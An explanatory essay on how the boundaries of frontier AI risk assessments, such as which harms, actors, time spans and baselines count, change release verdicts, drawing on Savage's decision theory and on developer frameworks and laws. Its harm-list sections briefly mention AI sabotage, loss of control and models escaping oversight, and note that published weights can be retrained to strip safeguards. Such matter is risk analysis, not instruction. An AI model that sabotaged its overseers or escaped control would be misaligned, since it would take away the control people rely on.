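# How the boundaries drawn around an AI deployment decision change its risk verdict

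## What is decided when an AI model is deployed or scaled up?

A deployment decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use a model and on what terms. A scaling decision is a choice to train a more capable model, usually with more computing power and data. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") systems support both decisions with a risk assessment, which ends in a verdict such as "low risk", "safeguards required" or "do not release". The assessors must decide what to count: which harms and benefits, whose conduct, how long a period, and what alternative to compare the model with. These choices set the boundary of the assessment. Two teams can agree on every measurement of a model and still reach different verdicts if they set different boundaries.

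### From training run to published weights

Training a language model starts with pretraining, a long phase in which software adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Later training shapes how the model behaves. Some dangers arise before the developer gives outsiders access, because a thief may copy the weights or the model may do something unintended while engineers are testing it. Starting a training run is therefore a decision to assess separately from release.

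On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted time to secure the weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits its users' intentions and human values. Press reports often fail to distinguish training from release. For example, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) covered the same announcement, although Anthropic had postponed training.

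Once a model exists, a company can deploy it internally, for its own use, whether or not it ever releases it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, generating data and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself. Anthropic had no plans to offer it to customers. A company can also divide internal use into stages. Lotz reported that Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable successors.

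The next widest release is to selected users. A developer may admit a few vetted customers, or give trusted customers a less restricted version of a publicly available model. Anthropic loosens restrictions for some users whose work its filters would otherwise block. With a public release, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the weights stay on servers the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control, because anyone can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

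The same model can therefore merit different verdicts for different decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, Meta's safety policy is to rate a model's risk for the kind of deployment proposed (closed, limited or with open weights). OpenAI varies its precautions by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 account of its practice, says that OpenAI keeps models under research in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), uses alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and adds protection against misuse at scale for external deployment.

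### Who decides, and on what documents

The developer makes most of these decisions. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do based on it. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

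Developers set out such procedures in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks they assess and what they will do when a model reaches a given capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

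A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the results of tests on its abilities and behaviour. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports, which cover the company's models and activities as of a given date. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. The two kinds of document refer to each other. For example, the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 discusses how the new test results change the analysis in the latest Risk Report.

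METR, an outside organization, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on AI systems doing AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because such a threshold marks a level of ability, and a capable model under good safeguards may still pose little risk.

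### Threshold rules and comparison rules

Reaching a verdict from the evidence requires a rule. Under a threshold rule, the company may go ahead if harm stays below a limit. Under a comparison rule, it checks whether going ahead is better than the alternatives, such as waiting, releasing to fewer people or not releasing at all.

Both rules draw on the idea of probability, a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that expresses how likely an event is. Engineers at a nuclear plant can estimate the chance that a valve will fail from records of past failures. For a catastrophe that has never happened there are no such records, and a probability then expresses someone's informed judgement. Expected value combines the probability of each outcome with how good or bad it would be. If the possible outcomes have values v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

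expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £50 has an expected value of 50p. This is the average payout over many such tickets, though no single ticket pays 50p.

The two rules can disagree, as in this invented example. A company estimates that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, and that such an accident would do 8,000 units of damage. The expected harm is 0.001 × 8,000 = 8 units. The company's limit is 10, so under the threshold rule it may release. The release would bring benefits worth 30 units, for a net value of 22. But a six-week delay would allow better safeguards, which would cut the chance of an accident to 1 in 4,000 and the expected harm to 2 units. The lost time would reduce the benefits to 27 units, so waiting has a net value of 25. That is higher than 22, so under the comparison rule the company should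 wait.

The threshold rule can also forbid a release that the comparison rule favours. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 in 500 and delay does nothing to reduce it (these numbers are invented too). Expected harm is now 16, above the limit, so the threshold rule forbids release. If the only alternative is to shelve the model for good, with a value of 0, the comparison rule favours release, because releasing it is worth 30 − 16 = 14.

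Real assessments rarely contain such sums. The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and when developers do give figures, they often get them by consulting experts. Developers therefore tend to define their limits by what a model can do, with two thresholds in sequence. If a model reaches a dangerous capability, the developer has to add safeguards, and it then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

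OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of capability for each field it tracks, such as biology or cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI will not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open a new kind of route to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development, regardless of any plans to release it.

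OpenAI first applied the higher level in September 2026, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards for release. The April 2025 version of its framework had been stricter on one point, calling for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified Critical-level safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had come near the threshold. Companies write most of these limits themselves and can revise them, which weakens the main attraction of a threshold rule, that outsiders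 know in advance what will count as too much.

Anthropic's policy combines the two rules. Its assessors discuss whether models have crossed capability thresholds and how much risk is left after safeguards. They must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which Anthropic calls a "risk-benefit determination". The comparison can cover much more than a single model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the company's whole strategy by arguing that it can make the overall risk from AI lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

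The six-week training delay also looks more like the result of weighing benefits against drawbacks than of crossing a threshold. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He named what the company would gain from the delay, and the drawback he gave was that six weeks is a lot in a race whose American leaders "are rarely more than a few months apart".

If every alternative is bad, a comparison rule still picks one, however dangerous it is. The result also depends on guesses about what would happen otherwise, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in guessing that holding back would achieve little. As a partial check, Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report themselves if the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other developers' systems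 already pose.

### Five boundary choices

Under either rule, the assessors have to draw a boundary, and they do so through five choices.

1. *Which consequences count?* A family that compares two flats by rent alone may take the cheaper one and then spend more than the saving on train fares. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is a choice of this kind, and the company deals with lesser harms outside the framework.

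2. *Whose actions count?* A shopkeeper who cuts prices will win customers if the shop across the road does nothing, and may only lose money if that shop cuts its prices too. An AI developer can assess its model and its users and stop there, or it can include what rival developers will do in response.

3. *What period counts?* A landlord who puts off mending a roof saves money this year and pays for it over the next ten. An assessment can end with the model in hand or take in the later models that it will help to build.

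4. *What is the baseline?* A new motorcycle is a dangerous purchase for a commuter who now takes the train. For one who now rides an old motorcycle with worn brakes, it is a safety improvement. OpenAI's threshold for biological help has a baseline written into it: the help must go beyond what a person could get from the tools available in 2021.

5. *One decision or many?* A council that considers a single request to pave over a front garden will find that it makes no noticeable difference to drainage. If the council approves a hundred such requests on the same reasoning, the street floods. A developer can likewise judge each release alone, or judge all its models and releases together.

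The choices affect one another. An assessor who looks five years ahead will find it hard to leave out rival developers, because they will have had time to react. The baseline will also have changed by then.

Every assessor has to draw a boundary, because a frontier model has no single purpose, people will use it in ways nobody has listed, and each use has further effects. The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping safety frameworks narrow. It says they suit dangers that AI makes materially worse, that could cause large-scale harm through a credible route, and that might be irreversible or strike too fast to correct. Concentrating on these lets specialists study a few threats closely instead of many superficially. Decision theorists also have to simplify; the statistician Leonard Savage called a simplified decision problem a "small world" and the full one a "grand world". Leaving something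 out of an assessment is therefore a fault only when including it would have changed the verdict.

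## When does a simplified decision give the same answer as the full one?

Decision theorists can say fairly exactly when an omission changes the verdict. In the classic treatment, *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage set out a way to write down any decision under uncertainty, and then asked what happens when a person writes down only part of it.

### States, acts and consequences

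A *state* of the world is a description of everything relevant to the decision. An *event* is a set of states. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person deciding, including things that matter to them only because they care about other people. An *act* assigns to each state the consequence that follows from choosing that act if that state is the true one.

In Savage's example, a cook is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook has three ways of dealing with a sixth, which may be rotten.

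| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Savage listed seven conditions, or postulates, on a person's preferences among acts. One is that someone who prefers f to g and g to h must not prefer h to f. He proved that anyone who meets all seven chooses as if they had a probability for each event and a number, the utility, for the worth of each consequence, and then took the act with the highest expected utility. If P(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of what act a brings in that state, then

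EU(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s),

where Σ means "add up over all the states". This is the expected value of the previous section, with utilities as the values.

The cook may not know whether one rotten egg would ruin an omelet. Savage therefore enlarges the table to four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and whether a rotten egg would ruin the omelet. The cook may also have to decide what to eat if the omelet is ruined. Savage then replaces the simple act with a plan, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is ruined. This turns a chain of decisions into one choice among plans. For an AI developer, "release the model, and withdraw it if serious misuse appears" is such a plan, but the developer can't carry it out after publishing the weights.

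### Small worlds and the grand world

Enlarging the table has no natural stopping point. Savage summed up the full approach as "Look before you leap", and the opposite approach as "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to the limit, looking before leaping means listing every possible policy for the rest of your life, considering each against every unknown state of the world, and choosing one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do it. Even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan that way.

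Savage called the complete decision problem the grand world. In practice, he said, people isolate a small world, a part of that problem simple enough for them to think through their options before acting. He could offer no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

Savage was more definite about what makes one world smaller than another. A person makes a smaller world by neglecting distinctions between states, so every original state is still included in it. If the world is a single brown egg, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state. If the world is the whole dozen, the same words cover 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. An assessor who writes "a serious misuse incident occurs" has likewise merged thousands of possible incidents into one state. Removing theft of the weights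 from the list of states altogether is a different operation, which Savage thought useful only for states the person regards as virtually impossible.

### Grouping states without changing the ranking

Merging states is harmless if the assessor fills in the merged table correctly. Take a group of states E. Once it is known that E has occurred, the probability of a state s within it is P(s | E) = P(s)/P(E). The conditional expected utility of act a in that group is

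u(a, E) = Σ P(s | E) u(a, s), adding over the states in E.

Multiply this by P(E) and add up over all the groups. Since P(E) × P(s | E) = P(s), the result is

Σ P(E) u(a, E) = Σ P(s) u(a, s) = EU(a).

If each cell of the smaller table contains its own act's average over the group, every act keeps the same expected utility, so the ranking cannot change. Using a figure that only seems typical of the group could change the ranking.

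Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, retells the statistician Glenn Shafer's version of the omelet problem, which shows the difference. In it, the cook realises that a guest can tell whether eggs are less than 36 hours old. Suppose the sixth egg is good with probability 0.9. Using invented utilities, a six-egg omelet is worth 10, a five-egg omelet 8 and no omelet 0. Having to wash the saucer lowers the utility by 1, and so does wasting a good sixth egg. If the cook ignores freshness, breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, breaking it into the saucer is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, and throwing it away is worth 7.1, so the cook should use the bowl.

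Now suppose that a fresh omelet is worth 6 more, and that there is an even chance that the eggs are fresh, whether or not the sixth is rotten. Freshness then adds 3 on average to any omelet, and nothing if there is no omelet. The bowl rises by 0.9 × 3 to 11.7, but the saucer rises by the full 3 to 11.8, so the cook should use the saucer. (Throwing the egg away comes to 10.1.)

The cook can get this answer without separate columns for fresh and stale eggs by keeping the original two columns and counting a six-egg omelet as 13, a five-egg omelet as 11 and a ruined one still as 0. Leaving freshness out gave the wrong ranking, even though the cook could not make the eggs fresher, because using the bowl risked losing the omelet's freshness along with the omelet. A release assessment goes wrong in the same way if it gives "serious misuse" the same severity under every option, when the serious misuse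 that gets past customer vetting would be milder than the serious misuse that follows a public release.

### Jones and the convertible

Savage also worried about where the numbers in a small world come from. In his example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep it. The simple analysis treats each option as a sure enjoyment. But the convertible's value depends on whether Jones gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and any car is a bad buy if illness in the family is about to leave him short of money. In the grand world, each of these small-world consequences is itself an act with uncertain results.

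Savage then supposed that Jones is offered lottery tickets with the cars and the cash as prizes. If Jones's choices among tickets satisfy the postulates, an observer can work out from them a probability for each event and a utility for each prize. Savage called a small world of this kind a pseudo-microcosm. It is a true microcosm only if its probabilities and utilities match those of the grand world. He proved that the utilities always match, because each prize's grand-world expected utility will serve, but that the probabilities may not. If h is a better prize than g, the probability that the observer infers for an event B is

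Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

Here E(h − g) is the average amount by which h exceeds g, and E(h − g | B) is the same average given that B occurs. The inferred Q equals the real P only if the better prize, h, exceeds g by the same average amount whether or not B occurs.

Suppose Jones thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the vacation. The convertible beats the sedan by 6 if he gets it and by 2 if he does not, which is 4 on average. The formula gives Q = 0.5 × 6/4 = 0.75. Jones therefore bets on the vacation as though it were 75 per cent likely, because winning the convertible is worth more to him if he gets the vacation. This two-state example cannot satisfy all of Savage's postulates, because one of them requires that events can be split ever more finely. His proof used a continuous case, in which the states are the points of a square and the small world merges all the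 points on each vertical line.

Jones still chooses correctly, since his bets reflect what the prizes are worth to him. The error comes when an assessor combines a probability from one source with an average value from another. Suppose a ticket pays the convertible if the vacation comes and the sedan if it does not. Multiplying the true probability of 0.5 by the average advantage of 4 makes the ticket look worth 2 more than a sedan for certain. It is actually worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 more, because the convertible's advantage is 6 when the vacation comes. A safety team makes the same mistake if it multiplies the chance of a cyberattack by the damage an attack would do on average across all conditions, when the conditions that make an attack likely also make it more damaging.

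This problem doesn't arise when the ticket depends on numbers drawn from a drum, because the worth of a car to Jones is unrelated to them. Savage thought a pseudo-microcosm was unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but he admitted that he had no workable test for one, because checking the condition means "taking the grand world much too seriously".

### When omitted consequences reverse the ranking

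Merging states keeps every consequence in the sum, if only as part of an average, whereas leaving a consequence out removes it. Let C be the amount by which release beats holding back on the consequences the assessor counted, and let O be the same difference for those left out. The full difference is C + O. If C is positive, the ranking reverses when O is less than −C. This reversal condition means that the omitted consequences, taken together, must favor holding back by more than the counted ones favor release.

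In this invented example, the counted effects favour release by 3, but the assessor has left out a harm that would score −4 if the company released the model.

| Omitted effect if released | Omitted effect if held back | Omitted difference | Full difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −4 | −1, so hold back |
| −4 | −4 | 0 | +3, so release |
| −4 | −2 | −2 | +1, so release |

The harm from release is the same in all three rows, so its size alone does not determine which option is better. A harm of −400 that happens under both options would not change the answer, while a harm of −4 that only release causes is enough to reverse it. A critic who points to a large omitted danger therefore has to show that the decision affects it, and a company cannot dismiss an omission as too small if the counted difference between the options is even smaller.

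Each omitted effect is weighted by its probability. If release has only an even chance of causing the −4, the omitted difference is −2 and release stays ahead. The omitted difference doesn't need to be measured exactly. With a margin of 3, it is enough to show that the difference cannot be worse than −3. Deciding when to stop looking for omitted effects still requires a separate rule.

This arithmetic assumes that the values of the counted and omitted effects can be added together. The omelet example violates that assumption, because freshness had value only if there was an omelet. In such cases the assessor has to value the effects in combination, and O is the full difference minus the counted difference.

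Leaving an option out of a comparison can lead to the wrong choice even if no consequence is left out. In the previous section's example of a six-week delay, waiting beat releasing by 25 to 22. A company that compared releasing the model only with shelving it would have released it, despite valuing both options correctly.

### When harm has a limit

Omissions affect a threshold rule differently, because the assessor compares harm with a fixed number instead of with another option. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the limit is 10 and the counted harm from release is 8, all of which release would cause. Once the counted benefits are included, release beats holding back by 3. The table shows the effect of counting one more thing under a limit on absolute risk (the total) and under a limit on marginal risk (the increase over a world without the release).

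| Newly counted | Comparison rule (+3 before) | Limit on absolute risk (8 before) | Limit on marginal risk (8 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 4 that only release causes | −1: hold back | 12: fail | 12: fail |
| Harm of 4 that happens either way | +3: release | 12: fail | 8: pass |
| Benefit of 4 that only release brings | +7: release | 8: pass | 8: pass |

Harm cannot be less than zero, so counting more kinds of harm can raise the total but never lower it. If the rule sets a limit on total harm, a longer list of harms can therefore turn a pass into a fail, but not the reverse. If the rule compares deploying with not deploying, a longer list can change the verdict in either direction, because some of the added harms may come from not deploying.

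Subtracting a baseline or an offsetting benefit can also turn a fail into a pass. A model with a total harm of 13 fails. The company may then argue that 4 of the 13 would happen without the release and report 9, which passes. Or it may subtract 4 units of harm that the model would prevent, for example by helping defenders, and also report 9. Either argument may be sound, but a reader of a risk assessment has most reason to check it when a pass depends on it. Anthropic's requirement of special board approval for cases that rest heavily on marginal risk fits that reasoning.

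All this holds only if the assessor adds harms together. If the assessor averages severity scores instead, listing more harms can make a dangerous model look safer. For example, a single harm scored at 12 is over the limit of 10, but listing a trivial harm scored at 2 beside it brings the average down to 7, which is under the limit.

### The sure-thing principle

Under a comparison rule, an assessor can ignore whatever the options have in common. In Savage's theory, the sure-thing principle justifies this. He gave the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

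The formal version is Savage's second postulate. Under this postulate, if two acts have the same consequences in every state outside some event B, their ranking does not depend on what those shared consequences are. The shared consequences add the same amount to each act's expected utility, so they cancel. A person can therefore compare the acts by considering only B.

A cautious developer that ranks options by their worst possible outcome cannot simplify its decision by leaving out disasters that have nothing to do with it. In an invented example, the worst result of release is −5 and the worst result of holding back is −2, so the developer holds back. If we add a state in which a war breaks out and both options end at −100, their worst outcomes are equal and the rule no longer favours either. The developer therefore has to search the grand world for such disasters before it can rank its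 options.

Many people break the sure-thing principle without following any such rule. The economist Maurice Allais offered them a choice between a fortune for certain and a gamble that would probably pay the same fortune, might pay a much larger one and had a slight chance of paying nothing. Many took the certain fortune. He then replaced the most likely outcome, which was the same fortune under both options, with nothing, and many of the same people switched to the gamble. Binmore (2017) writes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage's first answers to Allais were also inconsistent, and that he revised them until they agreed. Zappia, an economist at the University of Siena, writes that Savage defended his axioms against a later counterexample by Daniel Ellsberg but said he would consider a more realistic system if his critics could provide one.

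Someone who gives up the principle may want to abandon a plan after learning only something that the plan already allowed for. They may prefer the gamble while the shared outcome, nothing, is still likely. If they then learn that this outcome has not occurred, they face a choice between a certain fortune and a gamble with a small risk of nothing, and now they prefer certainty. If they had foreseen this change, they might have paid not to be told. For such a person, solving part of the problem separately can give a different answer from the plan for the whole, which someone working in a small world needs to rule out.

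### States must not depend on the choice

The businessman's reasoning is sound only if buying the property does not affect the election. A student might similarly reason that studying is wasted effort whether they pass or fail, and so decide not to study. That argument fails because studying changes the chance of passing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses studying for an exam to show the correct calculation, in which the probabilities vary with the act:

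EU(study) = P(pass if study) × u(study and pass) + P(fail if study) × u(study and fail).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing is worth 10, studying is worth −1, and the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.5 without. The expected value of studying is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, and that of not studying is 5. If the student instead uses the same chance of passing for both acts, say 0.7, the values become 6 for studying and 7 for not studying, which reverses the ranking.

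Savage's formula also works if we redefine the states to describe how things would respond to each act. Suppose the student would pass either way with probability 0.5, pass only by studying with probability 0.4, and fail either way with probability 0.1. Studying does not affect which of these three states is true, and the expected utilities are again 8 and 5. Savage did the same when he made "one rotten egg spoils an omelet" part of the state.

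For a model release, "an attack using AI takes place" is a poor choice of state, because release may make an attack more likely. A better one is "a group exists that would attack if it had this model". Similarly, for rival developers who would speed up in response, the state should be "rivals would speed up if this model were released".

In causal decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the probabilities can depend on the option chosen only through what the option causes, not merely through what it is evidence for. For example, a company tends to release models that did well in testing, so a release is evidence that the model is safe, but it does not make the model any safer.

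### Theories that work at any level of detail

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory in which the level of detail makes no difference. He did not separate acts, states and consequences. In his theory a person attaches a probability and a desirability, V, to propositions of every kind, including "I release the model". If X and Y cannot both be true, then

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

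The value of a broad description is the average of the values of the narrower ones it covers, weighted by probability. A six-egg omelet made in the bowl was worth 16 if fresh and 10 if stale, each with probability 0.45. The formula gives (0.45 × 16 + 0.45 × 10)/0.9 = 13, the figure the cook needed. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay that compares Jeffrey with Savage, calls this property partition invariance, meaning that an option's expected desirability is the same however one divides up the possibilities.

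James Joyce, another philosopher, carried the idea over to causal decision theory in 1999. The encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* describes Joyce's theory as achieving what Savage had wanted, a principle of expected utility that people can apply to summary small worlds without spelling out the grand one. David Lewis's causal theory lacks this feature because it needs a suitable set of states to begin with. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives Lewis's definition of a "rich" set as one where, once the act and the state are fixed, further facts about what depends on what make no difference to the value. Lewis's formula is not guaranteed to give the right answer with coarser states.

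Jeffrey's approach also avoids some strange demands in Savage's. Savage's theorem assumes that for every consequence there is a constant act, meaning one that brings about that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object that this requires an act that has you arriving by plane even in the state where the flight has been cancelled. They prove that two constant acts are enough, provided that each option has finitely many outcomes.

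Partition invariance ensures that a correct summary will agree with the correct details, but it does not supply the averages. A person who judges the value of "the release goes badly" without considering the ways it might go badly can still be far off. In a small world, that judgement replaces an analysis that nobody has done, and any error in it carries over into the ranking.

### How much the small world can be trusted

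Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, doubts that there is a grand-world answer for such judgements to match. Savage had presented his postulates as standards of rational choice, so people's mistakes could not refute them. Shafer replies that the argument for the postulates relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. In Shafer's view, people construct their probabilities and preferences when they face a problem, rather than already having a full set, and they construct the small world too. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, comparing the decision to a gambler's in a game of chance. The analogy is sometimes convincing, but a different kind of argument can be better.

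This seems true of many AI assessments. Testing a filter on thousands of harmful requests and counting how many get through is close to a game of chance. Estimating the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened is much less like one. Drechsler adds that nobody can check whether small-world probabilities agree with those of the grand world, and reports that Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction".

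Binmore would use Savage's theory only in small worlds, just as Euclid's geometry works for a triangle in a field but fails for one drawn across the surface of the earth. Savage's axioms make a person's opinions consistent but don't make them more accurate. Binmore thinks consistency is worth having when the person has considered in advance everything they might later learn and adjusted their judgements until they fit together, which nobody can do in a large world.

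Binmore cites Savage as saying that it would be ridiculous to use the theory anywhere else. But Savage was describing only the principle of looking before leaping "carried to its logical extreme". He objected that people cannot manage this, and elsewhere he wrote that taking the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. Binmore's argument does not depend on the quotation, however, and it counts against any company that presents one probability of disaster as the rational one.

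It has less force against the reversal condition, because an assessor can apply that condition knowing only a particular omission and roughly its direction and size under each option, without a complete grand world. Sometimes even that much is not known. Drechsler distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit into a small-world table: the person may be unable to settle on one set of probabilities, may not know what an act would lead to in a given state, or may have an incomplete list of states. In the invented example with a margin of 3, suppose the experts can say only that the omitted difference lies between −4 and −1. Release wins at one end of that range and loses at the other, so the analysis has not settled the question.

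A company that has different teams assess biological and cyber risks is working in several small worlds at once. Gyntelberg and Hansen (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"*, model this situation by giving each group of related decisions its own small world with ordinary probabilities. Extra conditions on preferences link these small worlds in a common grand world. Without some such link, it may not be possible to put the two teams' numbers on one scale.

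### Possibilities that nobody listed

So far, the omitted items have been things someone could name. In a discussion quoted in *G.A. Barnard's 101st Birthday* (2016), the statistician George Barnard asked Savage how important it was to list every hypothesis. Savage agreed that people cannot always do so, and suggested completing the list with a catch-all, "something else". He conceded that it would be especially hard to say how likely an observation was if "something else" were true. He thought the probability of the catch-all itself was usually "definitely very small".

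Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, separates two ways a list can fall short. A planner choosing an island site for a nuclear power plant may never think of a tsunami, or may think of one but not of the direction it might come from. In the second case the list is complete but too coarse, and averaging can deal with that as long as the options already being considered are the only ones. But a planner who has not thought about direction will not think of building a sea wall on the east side. In the same way, an assessor who lists only "misuse" may overlook a safeguard that works against one kind of misuse.

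Dietrich then asks how a person should revise their probabilities and utilities when they discover a new possibility. His rules preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the old events, and the ratios between the utility gaps separating the old outcomes. Karni and Vierø reached a similar result for probabilities in 2013 and called it "reverse Bayesianism". Suppose a company gives "no serious misuse" a probability of 0.8 and "serious misuse" 0.2. It then realises that a supplier might leak the weights, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The old probabilities shrink to 0.72 and 0.18, which are still in a ratio of four to one. The company has to judge the 0.1 for itself, because the rule does not determine it.

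Combined with the reversal condition, this gives a measure of how bad an unlisted possibility would have to be. Let release lead by 3 on average across the old states, let the new state have probability q, and let D be the difference between release and holding back if that state occurs. With the units of utility held fixed, the full difference is

(1 − q) × 3 + q × D.

For q = 0.1, the ranking reverses if D is below −27. For q = 0.01, it reverses only if D is below −297. Savage's remark that the catch-all has a very small probability is therefore much less reassuring when the unlisted possibilities include a catastrophe than when the damage they could do is limited.

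Keeping the old proportions is open to dispute. Binmore argues that people think harder about the possibilities they consider likely than about those at the edge of their attention. They would be foolish not to think again after a surprise, and they may then reasonably reverse their view of which of two events is more probable. The proportional rule is more convincing for some discoveries than for others. A leak at a supplier may have no bearing on how well the company's misuse filters work. But if engineers find a kind of attack that gets past the filters unnoticed, the old figure of 0.2 for serious misuse was based on a mistaken belief about how the filters worked, and the company should estimate it again.

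## Which harms do developers and laws count?

Assessors are less likely to overlook a harm when they work from a list drawn up in advance. AI developers have written such lists into their safety frameworks, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have written their own. All five lists compared below include biological weapons, but they differ over cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. A harm missing from a company's list cannot affect the verdict the company reaches under that list. The company may still act on the harm for other reasons, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release.

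### Five lists compared

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy sets thresholds for four threats, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them. It crosses the threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The other two threats are sabotage by a misaligned AI system that an important organisation relies on, and automated research fast enough to threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

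OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It puts nuclear and radiological weapons on a separate list for further research, along with several ways a model might escape oversight. OpenAI had also tracked persuasion but dropped it in this version.

Version 3 (September 2025) of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also includes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

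Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

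The fifth list is in California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and what the model does to cause it.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | no | research list only | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | no | yes | yes | yes | only without meaningful human oversight |
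| Sabotage or loss of control | yes | research list only | exploratory | yes | yes |
| Automated AI research | yes | yes | yes | not as a separate risk | no |
| Large-scale manipulation | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Only Anthropic's list has no entry for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Cyber had never been a formal category, but earlier versions had named it as a capability under active assessment. The policy doesn't explain the removals, but Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe.

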